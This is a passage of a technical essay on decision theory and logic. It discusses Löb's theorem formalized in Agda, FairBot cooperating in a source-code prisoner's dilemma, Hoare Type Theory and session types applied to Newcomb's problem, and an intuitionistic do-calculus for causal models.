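They also prove that the small language can't contain an interpreter for itself that works at every type. Such an interpreter would include a function from □Empty to Empty, and Löb's theorem would turn this into a proof of falsehood. So a predictor written in the agent's own language can't include a routine for running every program in that language. The predictor seems to need only a function from □Act to Act, which this result doesn't rule out. But that type doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because a function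 that ignores the code and always returns "one" also has it.

The versions of the proof differ in what they assume. The shortest adds Löb's theorem to the language as a rule and shows in 12 lines that the extended language is consistent if Agda is. Another takes about a hundred lines and assumes that the language has quines. A third replaces that assumption with simpler ones, including a function that puts code in quotation marks. Gross and colleagues leave it to others to build that function from more basic parts. In *Löb's Theorem*, Bailitis (2024) has since verified the theorem in Isabelle, another proof assistant, for a more traditional definition of provability that Lawrence Paulson had already constructed there.

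### FairBot

Gross and colleagues apply their method to a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. If both cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, it goes free and the other serves three years.

Each program, or bot, receives its own source code and its opponent's. It returns a proposition that is true exactly when the bot cooperates:

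| Bot | What it returns |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | A type with one value, which stands for truth |
| DefectBot | The empty type |
| FairBot | □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot) |

FairBot cooperates if and only if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let C be the proposition that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and let □C be the proposition that C is provable. By FairBot's definition, C is □C, so the function that returns its input is a proof of □C → C. Löb's theorem then yields C, so the two copies cooperate.

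In their main framework, Gross and colleagues leave this proof as an exercise. An appendix proves it in a simpler language that has Löb's theorem built in but can't express a general type of bots. The result there is slightly more general. If A and B are propositions such that □A → B and □B → A are provable, we can form a chain:

```
□A → □□A → □B → A
```

Löb's theorem then gives A, and the same argument with the letters swapped gives B. So if each of two bots cooperates whenever the other provably cooperates, both cooperate, even if their code differs.

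This argument is elegant but involves no counterfactuals. FairBot never computes how long it would spend in prison if it defected. According to a footnote, the paper's "if" is the logical one. Since C has a proof, the proposition that FairBot defects against its copy is an empty type, and there are functions from it to every sentence.

To get a useful answer, we can edit the first player and see what happens:

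| Edit to the first player | First player | Second player | First player's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 year |
| Change its move, but let the opponent read the old code | Defects | Cooperates | None |
| Replace its code with DefectBot and let the opponent read that | Defects | Defects | 2 years |

In the last row, the second FairBot would cooperate only if there were a proof of falsehood, and Gross and colleagues prove that there isn't one. Defecting thus looks a year better or a year worse than cooperating, depending on whether the edit changes the code that the opponent reads. The typed proof that the copies cooperate is valid whichever edit one prefers.

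The bots also return propositions rather than moves. To play the game, a program would have to find out whether its proposition is true, for instance by searching for proofs up to some length, and Gross and colleagues leave this step out.

### Contracts and messages as types

Richer type systems avoid some of these problems. In the 2000s, Aleksandar Nanevski, Greg Morrisett and Lars Birkedal developed Hoare Type Theory, which turns Hoare triples into types. A command of type {P} x : A {Q} satisfies the triple and, if it finishes, returns a value x of type A. Commands are separate from proofs, so they can use recursion safely. A command that loops forever may have the type {P} x : Empty {Q}, but it isn't a value of type Empty, so it doesn't prove falsehood.

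Procedure contracts also become types. The contract that an agent returns "one" is the type

```
OneBoxer = {true} r : Act {r = "one"}
```

and the earlier proof that any procedure meeting this contract earns $1,000,000 becomes a function:

```
OneBoxer → {true} total : Money {total = 1000000}
```

This function can be applied to an actual argument, because the program that returns "one" has the type OneBoxer. OneBoxer is non-empty even if the real agent is a two-boxer, which would make A() = "one" an empty type. So the contract keeps its main advantage over plain implication. But whoever writes the function still has to choose to use its one argument for both the prediction and the act. A causal decision theorist would use it only for the act and use the real agent for the prediction.

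Hoare Type Theory incorporates separation logic, a version of Hoare logic for reasoning about separate parts of a computer's memory. Under its frame rule, if {P} c {Q} is valid and R describes a part of memory that c doesn't use, then R is still true after c runs. The command that sets the agent's act doesn't use the memory cell for the opaque box, so the box keeps its contents, as causal decision theorists assume. But the frame rule doesn't settle whether an agent should begin its supposition at that command or earlier, before the predictor fills the box.

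Linear logic, which Taylor used for the five-and-ten problem, has a counterpart in communicating processes. Wadler reports that Luís Caires and Frank Pfenning connected session types, which describe communication protocols, to intuitionistic linear logic, and that he connected them to classical linear logic. Roughly, a proposition is a protocol, a proof is a process that follows it, and simplifying the proof corresponds to exchanging messages.

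The formula A & B, which offers a choice between A and B, is the type of a process that waits for its partner to choose one. If a cashier will hand over either $5 or $10 on request, the cashier's program must contain instructions for both requests, even if the agent always asks for $10. We can therefore find out what would have happened if the agent had asked for $5 by reading the unused instructions, which nothing in the agent's code contradicts.

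This doesn't help much with Newcomb's problem, because the predictor doesn't wait for a message from the agent. If she runs her own copy of the agent, that copy is a separate process. The protocols require each process to send either "one" or "two", but they don't require both processes to send the same message.

### An intuitionistic do-calculus

Mahadevan (2026), in *Intuitionistic j-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models*, puts Pearl's do-calculus in a framework whose logic is intuitionistic. The paper is mainly about combining causal conclusions from different settings, rather than connecting interventions with proofs. One might hope for that connection because intuitionistic logic was the first to have a matching programming language.

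Mahadevan starts with a collection of regimes, such as laboratories or experimental conditions, and gives each one an ordinary structural causal model. Certain families of regimes "cover" a broader situation, and a statement holds in that situation if it holds in every regime of some covering family. Mahadevan uses a topos, a mathematical structure with its own internal logic, to track which statements hold in which regimes and situations.

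One example uses a burglar alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. In the first regime, people only observe the alarm, and in the second, somebody sets it by hand. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent in both regimes, so they are independent in the broader situation. But in the first regime, an observer who hears the alarm and then learns that there was an earthquake has less reason to suspect a burglary. In the second, the earthquake is no evidence either way. Independence given the state of the alarm therefore fails for any cover that includes the first regime.

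Mahadevan's main result is that Pearl's three rules carry over to this setting. If a rule's condition holds in every regime of a cover, one can apply the rule in each regime and combine the results into a single equation for the broader situation. The proof requires that interventions, conditional probabilities and the rest of the causal structure stay compatible from one regime to another. Mahadevan doesn't claim that the resulting calculus is complete.

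The July 2026 revision withdraws some stronger claims from the first version, including that conditioning and intervention are dual in a precise category-theoretic sense and that conditioning on more variables never makes independent variables dependent. The burglar alarm example refutes the second claim, but an early argument in the revised paper still seems to depend on it. One premise of that argument is that moving to a more specific situation, which can include conditioning on more variables, can only block paths in the graph. The main theorem doesn't depend on this argument.

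The calculus could help an agent that doesn't know what kind of predictor it faces. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's algorithm in one regime and predicts from the agent's nationality in another. In both regimes, changing only the physical act doesn't change the probability that the box is full, so this conclusion also holds when the agent doesn't know which regime it is in. Changing the algorithm's output leaves that probability unchanged only in the second regime, so the calculus doesn't extend this conclusion to both.

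But the graph for each regime must already specify whether the prediction depends on the algorithm. Mahadevan assumes that somebody has supplied the models and covers, and writes that the logic "alone does not manufacture conditionals or interventions". The calculus also defines conditional probabilities only when the condition has positive probability, or when somebody supplies suitable conditional distributions separately. An agent that is certain to take one box therefore can't calculate the value of two-boxing by conditioning on that action.

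In one respect, the system does bring interventions inside the language, so not every formal language requires an intervention to be an edit from outside. Mahadevan defines an operator that takes a mechanism that determines Y from Z and other variables, along with a policy for choosing Z, and returns the distribution of Y under that policy. But the operator works only with a mechanism that already covers every value of Z, much as payoff already covered both bills.
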